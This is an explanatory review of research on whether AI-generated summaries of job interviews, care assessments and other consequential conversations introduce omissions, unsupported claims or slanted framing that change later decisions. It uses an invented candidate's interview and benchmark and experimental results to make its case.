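# Do AI summaries of job interviews and other consequential conversations distort the decisions built on them?

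## How a conversation becomes an AI summary and then a decision

An AI notetaker is software that records a conversation, transcribes it and uses a large language model to condense the transcript to a page or less. Recruiters use it in job interviews, social workers on home visits and doctors in consultations, and officials have tried similar software in asylum casework. The summary goes into a file. Later, someone who wasn't in the room, or who was but has forgotten most of the conversation, reads the file and decides whom to hire, what care to fund or whose account to believe. A summary that contains a mistake, leaves out something important or slants what the person said could change that decision. Researchers have only begun to measure how often this happens and whom it harms, and most of them have tested one step of the process at a time.

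The *source* is the recording or full transcript of the conversation. The *AI summary* is the shorter text that the language model writes from it. Product names tend to obscure the difference. Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* points out that "transcription tool" is increasingly a misnomer, because many of these applications also summarise, write reports or support decisions.

### How widely employers and public services use the tools

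Good figures on AI interview summaries are scarce. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% had AI in their HR departments and 27% had it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% had it somewhere in HR. The recruiting figure also covers résumé parsing, interview scheduling and job adverts, so the share that officially summarises interviews with AI must be lower. The figure may also miss recruiters who paste notes into ChatGPT unofficially. The only direct figure is from Isarta's *The AI Paradox in HR in Canada*, in which 34% of HR respondents used AI for interview note-taking and summarising. That is probably too high for employers in general, since only 24% of the organisations in the Canadian survey did not use AI in recruitment.

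Public services in Britain have gone further. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by a Christian charity, cites two findings from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI. The institute found that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription in social care and that 98% of general practitioners have access to such a tool through the Accurx platform, though the second figure doesn't show how many use it. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 40 English authorities have piloted a single product, Magic Notes. *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026) reviewed 101 published case studies from British councils and found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses. Councils choose which cases to publish, so the collection is better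 evidence of what they use AI for than of how well it works.

Surveys also show that many social workers use AI. Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* reports that 30% of 861 practitioners polled in 2025 used AI tools in their daily work, up from 21% in a similar poll in September 2024. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63.5% of 1,179 US social workers surveyed used AI in their current role and 29.1% used it for clinical documentation. Some of that documentation will be text that the social worker typed and the model tidied up, with no recording involved.

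### One interview, from the microphone to the hiring manager

Take an invented candidate, Dana, who wants to run operations for a chain of dental surgeries. A recruiter interviews her by video. The hiring manager, who will make the choice, is not on the call. The recruiter asks about a change that Dana led at work, and she answers:

> Last year our clinic moved to new booking software, and I ran the project with a colleague from IT. We went live three weeks late. Missed appointments fell by about a fifth over the next six months, but we also started sending text reminders that spring, so I can't say it was all the software. Two of the receptionists hated it at first, and I should have talked to them sooner. On the next project I started with the front desk.

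The first step is the recording, and anything it misses can't reach the file. Connections drop words, and people also switch the notetaker off. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (ABC News, 2026) passes on the advice to allow it for part of a meeting and keep delicate topics for afterwards. If Dana explains a gap in her employment after the recording stops, the file will show the gap without her explanation.

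Speech recognition comes next. Its accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If the system gets 80 of the 81 words in Dana's answer right but transcribes "can't" as "can", the word error rate is only about 1.2%, yet in the transcript Dana claims that the software did it all. The measure counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the". Meers and colleagues also cite several studies in which recognition was less accurate for certain accents, dialects and speech disorders.

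The software must then work out who said what. Many notetakers compute a voiceprint, or acoustic signature, for each speaker. Suppose the recruiter remarks, "So you were managing the whole front desk," and Dana replies that she managed only the project. If the software attributes the recruiter's line to Dana, the transcript will show her claiming a job she never held. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) guarded against such errors in *Resume-ing Control*. They interviewed 22 American recruiters about generative AI between September and December 2025, had Zoom transcribe the calls, and corrected spelling and turn-taking errors in the transcripts by hand.

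Next, the language model writes the summary, usually to somebody's specification. Magic Notes fits the conversation into a template. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed tells the software what to extract, such as a candidate's experience with enterprise-level clients. These instructions also determine what gets left out. If the software is told to extract "measurable results", the summary will include the fall in missed appointments but probably omit the receptionists and what Dana learned from them. The model may also add things, and every earlier mistake carries over. If the transcript has "can" where Dana said "can't", even a summary that follows the transcript perfectly will misreport Dana, and only someone who checks the audio will notice.

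From there the text moves into the candidate's file or onto a scorecard, a form with a field or a rating for each quality the employer wants. *AI powered recruiting*, a page by the interview software company Metaview, advertises tools that push scorecard data into the applicant tracking system (the database of candidates) without manual re-entry. Manual re-entry, though tedious, gives the recruiter a chance to notice a sentence that doesn't match their memory of the interview. A short field also leaves little room for doubt, so "Cut missed appointments by 20%" fits but the text reminders do not.

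In the last step, the hiring manager reads the candidate's file. One recruiter in the same study has the software summarise all of a candidate's answers and adds the summary to that file. The transcript is there too, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them." Another recruiter described an interview tool as "completely just transcript only" but also explained that it gathers everything a candidate said about pay. Most of the 22 participants felt firmly in charge of their hiring decisions. Surati and colleagues think these participants underestimate how much the software has already shaped those decisions, since it often writes the interview questions and the scoring rubric as well. The sample is small, and the researchers sought out people who already used generative AI, so the study shows that some employers use summaries this way but provides little evidence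 of how many do.

A human check could catch much of this. Fenning attributes the efficiency gains from note-taking tools partly to outputs that are "good enough" and that officers can easily review. But these outputs may still go unreviewed, and a thorough review takes time. Meers and colleagues quote Sandwell Council's estimate that Magic Notes cut administrative time by 63%. A social worker who replayed each hour-long visit to check the summary would lose much of the time saved.

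### Three ways a summary can go wrong

Suppose every earlier step worked and the model has Dana's answer word for word. Here are three summaries it might write.

1. Dana and an IT colleague led a team of six that moved the clinic to new booking software, three weeks late. Missed appointments fell by about a fifth, though text reminders began around the same time. Dana wishes she had talked to the receptionists sooner, and on her next project she did.
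2. Dana and an IT colleague moved the clinic to new booking software, three weeks late. Missed appointments fell by about a fifth over the next six months. Dana wishes she had talked to the receptionists sooner, and on her next project she did.
3. Dana's software project ran late, and two receptionists hated it at first; she admits she should have talked to them sooner. Missed appointments fell by about a fifth, but text reminders began that same spring and Dana could not say the software was the whole reason. An IT colleague shared the running of the project. On her next one she started with the front desk.

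The team of six in the first summary is an *unsupported statement*, a claim in a summary that the source does not support. Many people call this a hallucination. In the answer, Dana used the number six only to count months.

Everything in the second summary is true, but it leaves out the text reminders and Dana's own warning against giving the software all the credit. This is an *omission*, meaning a fact in the source that matters to the decision but is missing from the summary. The definition is limited to facts that matter to the decision because every summary leaves things out. Someone choosing an operations manager doesn't need to know, for example, that the reminders began in spring.

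The third summary is accurate and includes the important facts, but it makes Dana look like a weak candidate. It opens with the delay and the unhappy receptionists, uses "admits" to make a reflection sound like a confession, and mentions the colleague in a sentence that seems to reduce Dana's credit. This is *framing*, meaning wording, order and emphasis that change the impression a text gives without making any statement false. A summary that opened with the missed appointments and replaced "admits" with "recognised" would make her look like a strong candidate using the same facts.

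These errors need different checks. To find unsupported statements, a checker compares each claim in the summary with the source. To find omissions, the checker goes through the source with some prior idea of what matters for the job and looks for those points in the summary. Framing errors pass both checks, so detecting them requires seeing what readers conclude from the summary. A hiring manager who has only the summary would struggle to do any of this. She might ask Dana about the team of six at a second interview, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to ask about text reminders.

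CARE mentions real cases of unsupported statements in social care, where official records contained false warnings of suicidal ideation. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes a study that found a problem with framing. When researchers used Gemma, a Google language model, to generate and summarise case notes, it played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's.

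### Whether the decision changes, and whether it gets worse

An error in the summary doesn't always change the decision. If Dana lacks a qualification the job legally requires, the imaginary team of six won't affect the hiring decision. *Distortion* is the difference between the decision a reader makes from the summary and the decision the same reader would make from the source. A *decision flip* occurs when the summary changes the reader's top choice.

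Suppose the manager, working from the full transcripts, would give Dana 4.1 out of 5 and her nearest rival 3.9. If a slanted summary lowers only Dana's score by 0.3, the rival gets the job. If the summaries lower both scores by 0.3, Dana still wins, though both candidates could now fall below a fixed pass mark. If the rival's original score were 3.2, Dana would win in either case. A summariser that lowers every candidate's score equally may therefore distort a ranking less than one that lowers a few candidates' scores and leaves the rest unchanged. An employer can't tell from the average error rate which kind it has bought.

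Measuring distortion is difficult because a manager who has read the summary can't then read the transcript with a fresh mind. A manager may also rate the same transcript differently a month later, even with no summary involved. Researchers have to measure this normal variation and count only what exceeds it as distortion.

Even a clear distortion in a summary does not prove that the decision got worse. A decision based on the full recording is not necessarily right, because a manager may also respond to the candidate's small talk, nerves, charm or accent. A summary that omits these could change the choice and improve it, or it could leave a bad choice unchanged. Judging whether the decision got worse requires a standard from outside the interview, which in hiring is usually later job performance. The correlation between a selection score and that performance is the score's *validity*.

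The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) treats these matters separately, with distinct entries in its evaluation list for coverage of job-relevant competencies, factual grounding in the candidate's materials, and whether a score predicts a defensible criterion. It also describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that followed applicants beyond the interview, to job offers, starts and short-term retention. The second question requires this kind of outcome data, but the experiment compared AI interviewers with human ones, so it cannot isolate the effect of a summary. Outside hiring, the standard for a care assessment might be whether the person's needs were met. For an asylum claim, it might be whether the decision was legally correct, which is much harder to observe than a resignation.

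### What the summary replaces

Before AI notetakers, few hiring managers read full transcripts. They got a recruiter's notes, a scorecard filled in partly from memory, or a quick word after the call. Human note-takers can also invent, omit and slant details, and there is a good deal of research on interview notes. A fair test of AI summaries should therefore compare them with both the full conversation and the notes a person would have taken.

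Comparing the summary with the source shows how much summarising loses, while comparing it with human notes shows whether the employer is better or worse off than before. The two results can easily differ. Suppose Dana's answer held ten facts relevant to the job, and the summary kept seven where the recruiter's notes would have kept four. The summary loses three of the ten facts but is still the better record, so the employer should keep the tool and have managers open the transcript when a choice is close. If the notes would have kept eight, the tool saves time but produces a poorer record.

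Meers and colleagues compared AI summaries with notes in a survey experiment that measured perceived fairness, not accuracy. They gave 1,102 carers in England a story about Alex, who has mobility problems and meets a social worker for a care assessment. In one version the social worker types notes, in another she checks and corrects an AI summary, and in the third she uses the AI summary unchecked. The carers then said whether the process gave the social worker enough information for a fair decision. Net agreement, the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed, was similar for typed notes (+38.6 points) and the checked summary (+42.9), but was −14.2 for the unchecked one. The recruiters' accounts sound closer to the unchecked version.

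A University of Oxford project on general practice will compare notes written by doctors with notes generated by AI scribes, as notetakers are called in medicine. Such comparisons are difficult because the tool also changes the conversation. Solihull Council reported that its social workers could concentrate fully on the person in front of them once they no longer had to write, which may draw out better answers. Note-taking may also suffer. One recruiter in the study by Surati and colleagues doubted that people new to the job take as many notes. If researchers ask an interviewer to write notes while the notetaker is running, the interviewer may take less thorough notes because there is a backup. The AI summary would then be compared with weaker notes than the ones it replaced.

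## How accurate and complete AI summaries are in benchmark tests

Summarisation benchmarks test one step between a job interview and a hiring decision, the writing of a summary from the transcript. To compare language models, researchers have them summarise the same set of transcripts, and a scorer uses a fixed method to check each summary against its transcript. In a large benchmark from June 2026, the best model left out about a fifth of the important facts in meetings, while fewer than 2% of its statements lacked support in the transcript.

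### Scoring a summary fact by fact

Researchers used to score a summary by counting the words it shared with one that a person had written. Like the word error rate, that measure barely changes when "can't" becomes "can". TofuEval, a benchmark from 2024, instead had people check each sentence for errors. According to *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), TofuEval covered only 100 dialogues and five models, and its longest transcript was about 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper's own benchmark, OmniCSEval, covers 1,800 conversations of up to 32,000 tokens and 28 models. It also scores each fact separately, because one sentence can contain both true and false claims.

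Dana's answer about the booking software shows how this works. The scorer first lists the key facts in the source. Ten would do:

1. The clinic moved to new booking software.
2. Dana ran the project.
3. A colleague from IT ran it with her.
4. It went live late.
5. Missed appointments fell by about a fifth.
6. Text reminders started the same spring.
7. Dana can't credit the software with the whole fall.
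8. Two receptionists hated it at first.
9. She should have talked to them sooner.
10. She started her next project with the front desk.

Next, the scorer splits the summary into single statements. It then looks for each key fact in the summary and for each of the summary's statements in the source. That gives three scores:

- **Completeness** = key facts that appear in the summary ÷ all key facts in the source
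- **Faithfulness** = statements in the summary that the source supports ÷ all statements in the summary
- **Conciseness** = summary sentences that contain at least one key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary

The earlier summary with the invented team of six makes nine statements, and the source supports eight of them, so it scores 89% for faithfulness. It includes eight of the ten key facts, so it scores 80% for completeness. The summary that drops the text reminders and Dana's caveat scores 100% for faithfulness and 70% for completeness. The slanted summary, which makes Dana look like a weak candidate, scores highest, with 100% for faithfulness and either 90% or 100% for completeness, depending on whether the scorer accepts "software project" as a mention of the booking software. All three get full marks for conciseness.

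The 28 models wrote 50,400 summaries, too many to score by hand, so Zhou and colleagues used other language models for most of the scoring. Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts, then reviewed its list and removed 4,759. Four of the researchers reviewed the removed facts and restored 1,659. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the summaries into statements and made the comparisons in both directions. None of the scoring models was among the 28 being tested.

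### What the models scored

OmniCSEval draws 300 conversations from each of six settings. Every model was told only to summarise the conversation, with no template or length limit. The table gives completeness and then faithfulness, in per cent, for three well-known models.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 80.7 / 98.2 | 61.6 / 97.7 | 36.5 / 97.6 |
| Medical consultations | 91.2 / 96.5 | 80.2 / 96.5 | 73.7 / 96.5 |
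| Broadcast interviews | 70.1 / 97.5 | 60.1 / 96.4 | 50.4 / 96.7 |
| Customer service | 91.1 / 95.8 | 81.6 / 95.6 | 80.2 / 96.1 |
| Everyday chats | 81.8 / 93.1 | 75.6 / 93.4 | 74.1 / 93.9 |
| Screenplays | 75.1 / 97.1 | 63.1 / 96.3 | 42.5 / 96.8 |
| All six | 81.7 / 96.4 | 70.4 / 96.0 | 59.6 / 96.3 |

These models score similarly on faithfulness but very differently on completeness. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small model, had the lowest completeness score on meetings, at 19.2%, yet the judge found support for 96.9% of its statements. A summariser can therefore leave out about four-fifths of the important content and still score very high on accuracy. If a vendor advertises only an accuracy figure, a buyer should ask about omissions.

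None of the settings is a job interview. Medical consultations are closest in form, with two speakers, one of whom asks most of the questions, but they average only about 1,100 tokens. A 45-minute job interview would probably run to 8,000 or more, which is closer to the meetings, at about 10,000. The completeness scores for meetings may therefore be the better guide to interviews, though meetings average eight speakers, and conversations with fewer speakers should be easier to summarize.

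Some of the models reason, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. GLM-4.6 provides the cleanest test of what this adds because it can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, its completeness on meetings rose from 38.3% to 51.0%, while its faithfulness fell from 97.8% to 97.3%. Across all settings, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored higher than its ordinary one on completeness (71.7% versus 60.1%) and slightly lower on faithfulness (95.7% versus 96.2%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model pick out key content but increases the risk of hallucination. The drop in faithfulness is small in most of their comparisons, and GLM-4.6's overall faithfulness was the same with and without reasoning.

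GPT-5 led on completeness, but more than a third of the sentences in its meeting summaries contained no key fact. An interview template with short fields would not leave room for that padding, and it is unclear from these scores which facts GPT-5 would keep if it had to write half as much.

The models in the benchmark are also getting old. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and comparable scores for conversations summarised by 2026 models are hard to find. GPT-5's completeness score on meetings was more than double that of the GPT-4o version in the table, which is nine months older, while its faithfulness score was 0.6 points higher. Today's best models probably omit less than GPT-5 did, but there is less reason to expect that they have stopped making unsupported statements. Employers may also use smaller models because they are cheaper, and GPT-4o-mini scored 27.6% for completeness on meetings.

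### What 98.2% faithfulness means for a single file

The 50,400 summaries contained about 1.1 million statements, or roughly 22 each. In GPT-5's meeting summaries, 98.2% of statements were supported. If every statement had that chance of being supported and errors were independent, a summary with 22 statements would have about a 67% chance (0.982²²) of being fully supported. Roughly one summary in three would therefore contain at least one unsupported statement. For a shortlist of five candidates with one summary each, the chance of at least one summary containing an unsupported statement would be about 86%.

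The figure of 22 statements is an average over all models and settings, and GPT-5's meeting summaries may well be longer. If each had 40 statements, about half of the summaries would contain an unsupported one.

Whether errors occur independently matters even more. At a faithfulness score of 98.2%, a summary of 22 statements has 0.4 errors on average. If no summary ever had more than one error, 40% of summaries would be flawed, but if errors came in groups of four, only 10% would be. They probably do come in groups to some extent, since a model that confuses two speakers can get a whole passage wrong. The faithfulness score is the same either way, but a hiring manager would see very different files. Spread-out errors would put a single slip in many candidates' files, and most of those slips won't affect anything, while grouped errors would leave most files clean and a few that partly describe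 somebody else.

The 98.2% may be too high, because the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared its labels with those of graduate students on 120 summaries. On whether the source supported a statement, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported statements) was 87.1%. It rejected only about 5% of statements in the whole benchmark, so it can't have rejected many supported ones. Most of the shortfall must come from unsupported statements that it accepted, perhaps a fifth to a quarter of them. If it accepted a quarter of GPT-5's unsupported statements and rejected no supported ones, the share of GPT-5's summaries that are flawed would rise from one in three to about 41%.

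In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, a second team (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026) found the same leniency in a similar AI judge. Two annotators rechecked 741 of the judge's decisions about meeting summaries. When both disagreed with the judge, it had been too lenient 87–94% of the time, so the team advises treating such scores as upper bounds.

### Whether people write better summaries

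Zhou and colleagues also scored the human-written summaries that came with the original datasets. The human summaries of meetings scored 15.1% for completeness and 80.8% for faithfulness, lower than all 28 models on both measures. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the software summarises meetings better than human note-takers do.

In the same month, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite. The study compared human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Crowd workers, who did not know which summaries were human, ranked the human summary above a given model's 66–90% of the time. They rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, but found GPT's and Claude's more coherent. The material was Chinese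 fiction, science articles, news, recorded academic talks and EU law, and included no conversations.

Some of the clash may come from that difference in material, but much of it comes from how each team measured quality. The most obvious cause is length. The human summaries of meetings in OmniCSEval average about 113 tokens, while the key facts for a meeting take up about 393. A summary of that length would have room for less than a third of the key facts, even if it contained nothing else and used the same wording. The writers were mostly producing a few sentences, so their summaries lost marks for leaving out facts that would have taken about a page. For broadcast interviews, the human summaries average 47 tokens against 265 tokens of key facts, and their completeness is 17.7%. In medicine, the human summaries are longer than the list of key facts, and their completeness is 81.8%. Length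 doesn't explain every score, since the summaries of screenplays were also longer than the key facts but contained only half of them.

The list of key facts also favours the models. Gemini 3 Pro generated the list, and about 94% of the facts went in without human review. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' judgments of what is important in a text are largely similar, but match people's judgments only weakly. A list generated by one model therefore tends to favour another model's summary, even if the models come from different companies. In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, crowd workers judged informativeness for themselves.

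Faithfulness scores depend partly on what the judge accepts as support. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted only what the conversation supported, so it counted true background that a person added from outside as an error. Liu and colleagues checked claims against outside knowledge, and human summaries scored higher than the models' under all four of their checking methods. When they reran the check against the source alone, human summaries fell below the models' average only for science articles, where the instructions had invited explanations of technical terms. Outside knowledge can therefore explain only part of the 80.8%. The stricter standard is still the right one for interview files, because a recruiter who knows that Dana's clinic was short of staff that year and records it as part of her answer is attributing to her something she didn't say.

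Human judges are also imperfect. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined labels that people had given to summaries of news articles. When two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. The adjudicators were two of the study's authors and could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. The graduate students who tested DeepSeek-V3.2 could also consult other language models on hard cases, so their agreement with it partly reflects agreement among models.

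Neither study tested anything like a recruiter's notes. The medical summaries in OmniCSEval come closest, because they follow a professional format and somebody might act on them. The human summaries of medical consultations were about as complete as Gemini 2.5 Pro's (81.8% against 80.2%), more complete than GPT-4o's and less complete than GPT-5's. Even this comparison is biased in the humans' favor, because for 130 of the 300 consultations, health professionals invented a dialogue to fit an authentic clinical note, so the note naturally covers most of the dialogue.

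### Errors that only conversations produce

A news article has one voice, but a conversation has at least two, and the summary has to turn "I" and "you" into a third-person account. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, set out the errors this can cause and had trained annotators look for them in 192 summaries. Four of their categories matter especially in a job interview:

- *Speaker misattribution* credits words to the wrong person, as when the recruiter's guess about Dana's old job becomes her own claim.
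- *Wrong turn sequence* changes the order of the conversation. If Dana brings up the text reminders unprompted and the summary has her concede them after a question, she looks less candid than she was.
- *Wrong linking* joins details that belong apart, for example by attaching the three-week delay to Dana's next project.
- *Viewpoint distortion* turns something a speaker said into an established fact. "Dana says missed appointments fell by a fifth" becomes "Missed appointments fell by a fifth".

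Viewpoint distortion occurred in 20.8% of the summaries. Ramnath and colleagues consider it acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in settings such as a bank's calls with its customers. Hiring is surely also a setting where it is a problem, because almost everything a candidate says about past work is a claim the employer has yet to check, and a manager who takes that claim as fact may not ask the referee about it.

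Of the summaries, 70.3% had at least one hallucination error, a category that excludes viewpoint distortion. That is about twice the one-in-three estimate for GPT-5, although these summaries averaged only four or five sentences. They came from an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the annotators were strict, counting exaggeration and changed order as errors. The conversations were chats between people and an AI assistant, so the exact percentage is a poor guide to interview summaries. The result does show that the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error.

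Fact-by-fact scoring can also miss some of these errors. Splitting a summary into single statements removes their order, so a summary with its turns reversed may pass every check. Model judges do poorly even when given a definition of each error and some examples. In the same study, the best of four judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a balanced accuracy of 68.4% at spotting summaries with a hallucination, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 reached 55.0% at spotting changes of meaning. A vendor that has one model check another's interview summaries would still miss many of these errors.

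### What summarisers tend to leave out

If omissions were random, they would add noise to hiring decisions but favour no one in particular. Several studies have found patterns in them.

Where a remark falls in a conversation can affect whether a summary includes it. Almost 30% of the summaries that Ramnath and colleagues examined skipped at least one whole turn, most often from the middle of the conversation. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that the order of speakers in a debate affected how well a summary covered them for every model tested except GPT-5. Summarising the debate in parts and then combining the parts reduced the problem. In a structured interview, where every candidate gets the same questions in the same order, answers to the middle questions would lose detail for everybody, which would most disadvantage the candidates who are strongest on those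 questions.

Summaries also tend to omit expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese medical videos on YouTube with shortened versions. Summarising removed many conversational hedges, which are informal phrases that weaken a claim, and added a smaller number of formal ones. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites similar results from Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of scientific studies often leave out the limits of a finding and overgeneralise its conclusions.

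Developers sometimes remove hedges on purpose. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts facts from a meeting before it writes the summary. The developers instruct the model to filter out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...", along with filler such as "OK". This makes sense for minutes, whose readers want to know what the group decided. In an interview, the same filter could remove "I can't say it was all the software", the sentence that best shows how carefully Dana reads evidence. A rival's claim to full credit for a similar result would stay in, and the two files would look alike.

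### What the benchmarks leave out

OmniCSEval contains typed chats, film scripts and role-played consultations, which are tidier than a video call with a poor connection. It also includes automatic transcripts of council meetings, but the scorer checks each summary only against the transcript, so a summary loses no marks for repeating a speech recognition error.

These tests also don't require anyone to make a decision, so an employer can't tell from a completeness score of 80% whether the missing fifth would have changed their decision.

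The scores also weight every key fact equally. One OmniCSEval conversation is a meeting about the design of a remote control. Its key facts include that the target price is 25 euros and that a designer drew a dolphin to represent freedom. Omitting either lowers a summary's score by the same amount. In Dana's case, a summary that omits only the late launch and one that omits only her caveat about the software would both get 90%, though the first omission makes her look more punctual and the second removes evidence of her judgement.

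*OmitEHR* (2026) presents a method for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records and rating how serious they are. A model trained on summaries that clinicians wrote in the past estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record. The method separately checks whether the AI summary covers that sentence. The more likely clinicians would be to include a missing sentence, the more serious the omission. An employer could try the same with old interview notes, but the method would also reproduce the note-takers' habits. If recruiters rarely wrote down candidates' caveats, it would not count a missing caveat as serious.

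Which facts are important also depends on the reader. The system by Kirstein and colleagues can answer nine questions about a reader's goals and expertise before it selects any facts. From Dana's interview, it would select one set of facts for the manager who wants to know whether she can run a project and another for the IT lead who wants to know why the launch was late.

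## Experiments in which a model decides from the summary

Researchers can test whether a summary changes a decision by having one language model write the summary and a second model make the decision twice, once from the source and once from the summary. A model suits this test because, unlike a hiring manager, it can read the summary with no memory of the source. A June 2026 experiment used this design on earnings calls, in which company executives present their results and answer analysts' questions. Short summaries changed about a quarter of the deciding model's judgements, compared with about 6% when the model read the same call again.

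### How the comparison works

Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, called the goal *decision faithfulness*, meaning that a model should reach similar decisions from the summary and the full text. The 2026 experiment, *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measures how far a summary falls short of this in two ways. Both start from the probabilities the deciding model gives each possible label, averaged over three readings.

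- **Decision flip rate** = documents whose most probable label changes when the model reads the summary instead of the source ÷ all documents
- **Total variation distance** = ½ × the sum, over all labels, of |probability from the summary − probability from the source|

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose a model reads Dana's full interview and gives "hire" 50%, "unsure" 30% and "reject" 20%. From a summary, it gives 40%, 45% and 15%. The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15, and this is a flip because the top label changes from "hire" to "unsure". Her rival's probabilities go from 80%, 15% and 5% to 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance is larger, at 0.20, but there is no flip because "hire" is still the top label. Across the two candidates, the flip rate is 50% and the average distance is 0.175. Flips are easier to interpret,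 but they depend on how close each case was to begin with.

Models also change their decisions when no summary is involved. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that models acting as judges differed roughly 40-fold in how often they changed their own verdicts on rereading, from about 0.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An experiment therefore has to measure how often the models it uses do this.

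### How many decisions changed

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* uses 297 earnings calls and 300 sections of quarterly reports in which management discusses its results, all from the S&P 100, a group of large American companies. The summarising model picked the 20 most important facts and wrote one bullet point for each, which came to between 4% and 5% of the source's length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then estimated whether the text implied a bearish (below −5%), neutral, or bullish (above +5%) return on the company's shares over the next quarter.

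Plain summaries by GPT-5.4-mini flipped 24.9% of decisions on calls and 31.5% on filings, while rereading the source flipped 5.7% and 7.0%. The average distance also roughly tripled, from 0.041 to 0.128 on calls and from 0.050 to 0.153 on filings. Subtracting the rereading rate suggests that summarising itself changed the decision on about one call in five and one filing in four. These estimates are approximate because random variation can hide a flip as well as cause one.

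The effect appeared in both deciding models. The reported averages and spreads imply that one changed its decision on about 3% of filings when rereading them and the other on about 11%, but each changed its decision on about 30% or more when given the summaries. Summaries from each of the four summarising models tested changed more than twice as many decisions as rereading did. When the deciding models chose among five labels instead of three, plain summaries still changed the decision on 30.7% of calls and 36.0% of filings.

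### Lost caveats explain some of the flips

To find out what the summaries had lost, the researchers had a model split each source into single facts and sort them into three types. *Headline* facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in sales. *Context* facts, such as a caveat, a comparison or an offsetting loss, affect how to interpret a headline. The rest is *boilerplate*. In Dana's interview, the fall in missed appointments would be a headline and the text reminders would be context.

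In the filings, context made up 25% of the facts in the source but only 9% of those in the summary. At that rate, a 20-bullet summary would have about two bullets of context instead of the five needed to match the source.

The researchers then added the missing context back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. On filings, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16–19%, so the extra length alone can't explain the difference. This test matters because the sorting was partly circular. The model that sorted the facts was told to label a fact as context if removing it would change how the deciding model read a headline.

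Lost caveats explain much less of the change in decisions on the calls, which are more like interviews. The summaries of calls kept most of the context, and restoring what was missing reversed 33% of the flipped decisions, compared with 19–27% for the other facts. Plain summaries still flipped a quarter of the decisions, so something else must be changing them, perhaps the choice of headlines or the wording.

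A fact can also lose influence when it is summarised. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a software agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks and periodically summarises its own history to save space. They compared the agent's choice of next action with the choice it would have made with its full history. The total variation distance between the two was 0.149 when the most recent events stayed in their original wording, 0.233 when they were summarised and 0.289 when they were left out. On this measure, the summary preserved only about 40% of the benefit of keeping the original text. They could not fully separate facts that the summary dropped from facts that it kept but the agent used poorly.

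*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the lost caveats. It looked at what summaries kept from 44 real working sessions between users and AI agents. About 81% of the users' 269 requirements survived, but instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often infer from the unfinished work what it was building, but not what the user had forbidden. A hiring manager has a similar problem, since Dana's résumé might mention the new booking software but is unlikely to mention her doubts about its effect.

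### Different summarisers favour different decisions

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, the summarising models also pushed decisions about the same company in different directions, making the deciding models more bearish in some cases and more bullish in others. On average, two summarisers led to the same decision on only 75% of documents. Some of that disagreement arises because a deciding model can change its decision when it rereads the same text, but most of it is probably due to the summaries.

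In hiring, this matters most when candidates for the same job go through different software. If one recruiter uses an AI notetaker to summarise Dana's interview and another pastes her rival's transcript into ChatGPT, the manager is comparing two summarisers as well as two candidates. The same could happen if a vendor switches models halfway through a round of interviews. Using one model for everybody would remove that source of unfairness, though its errors would still vary from candidate to candidate.

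### Asking for context and choosing between rival summaries

The simplest remedy was a better prompt. It stated what decision the reader would make and included an instruction to keep the context needed to interpret a number, such as last year's figure or a caveat. The length limit stayed about the same.

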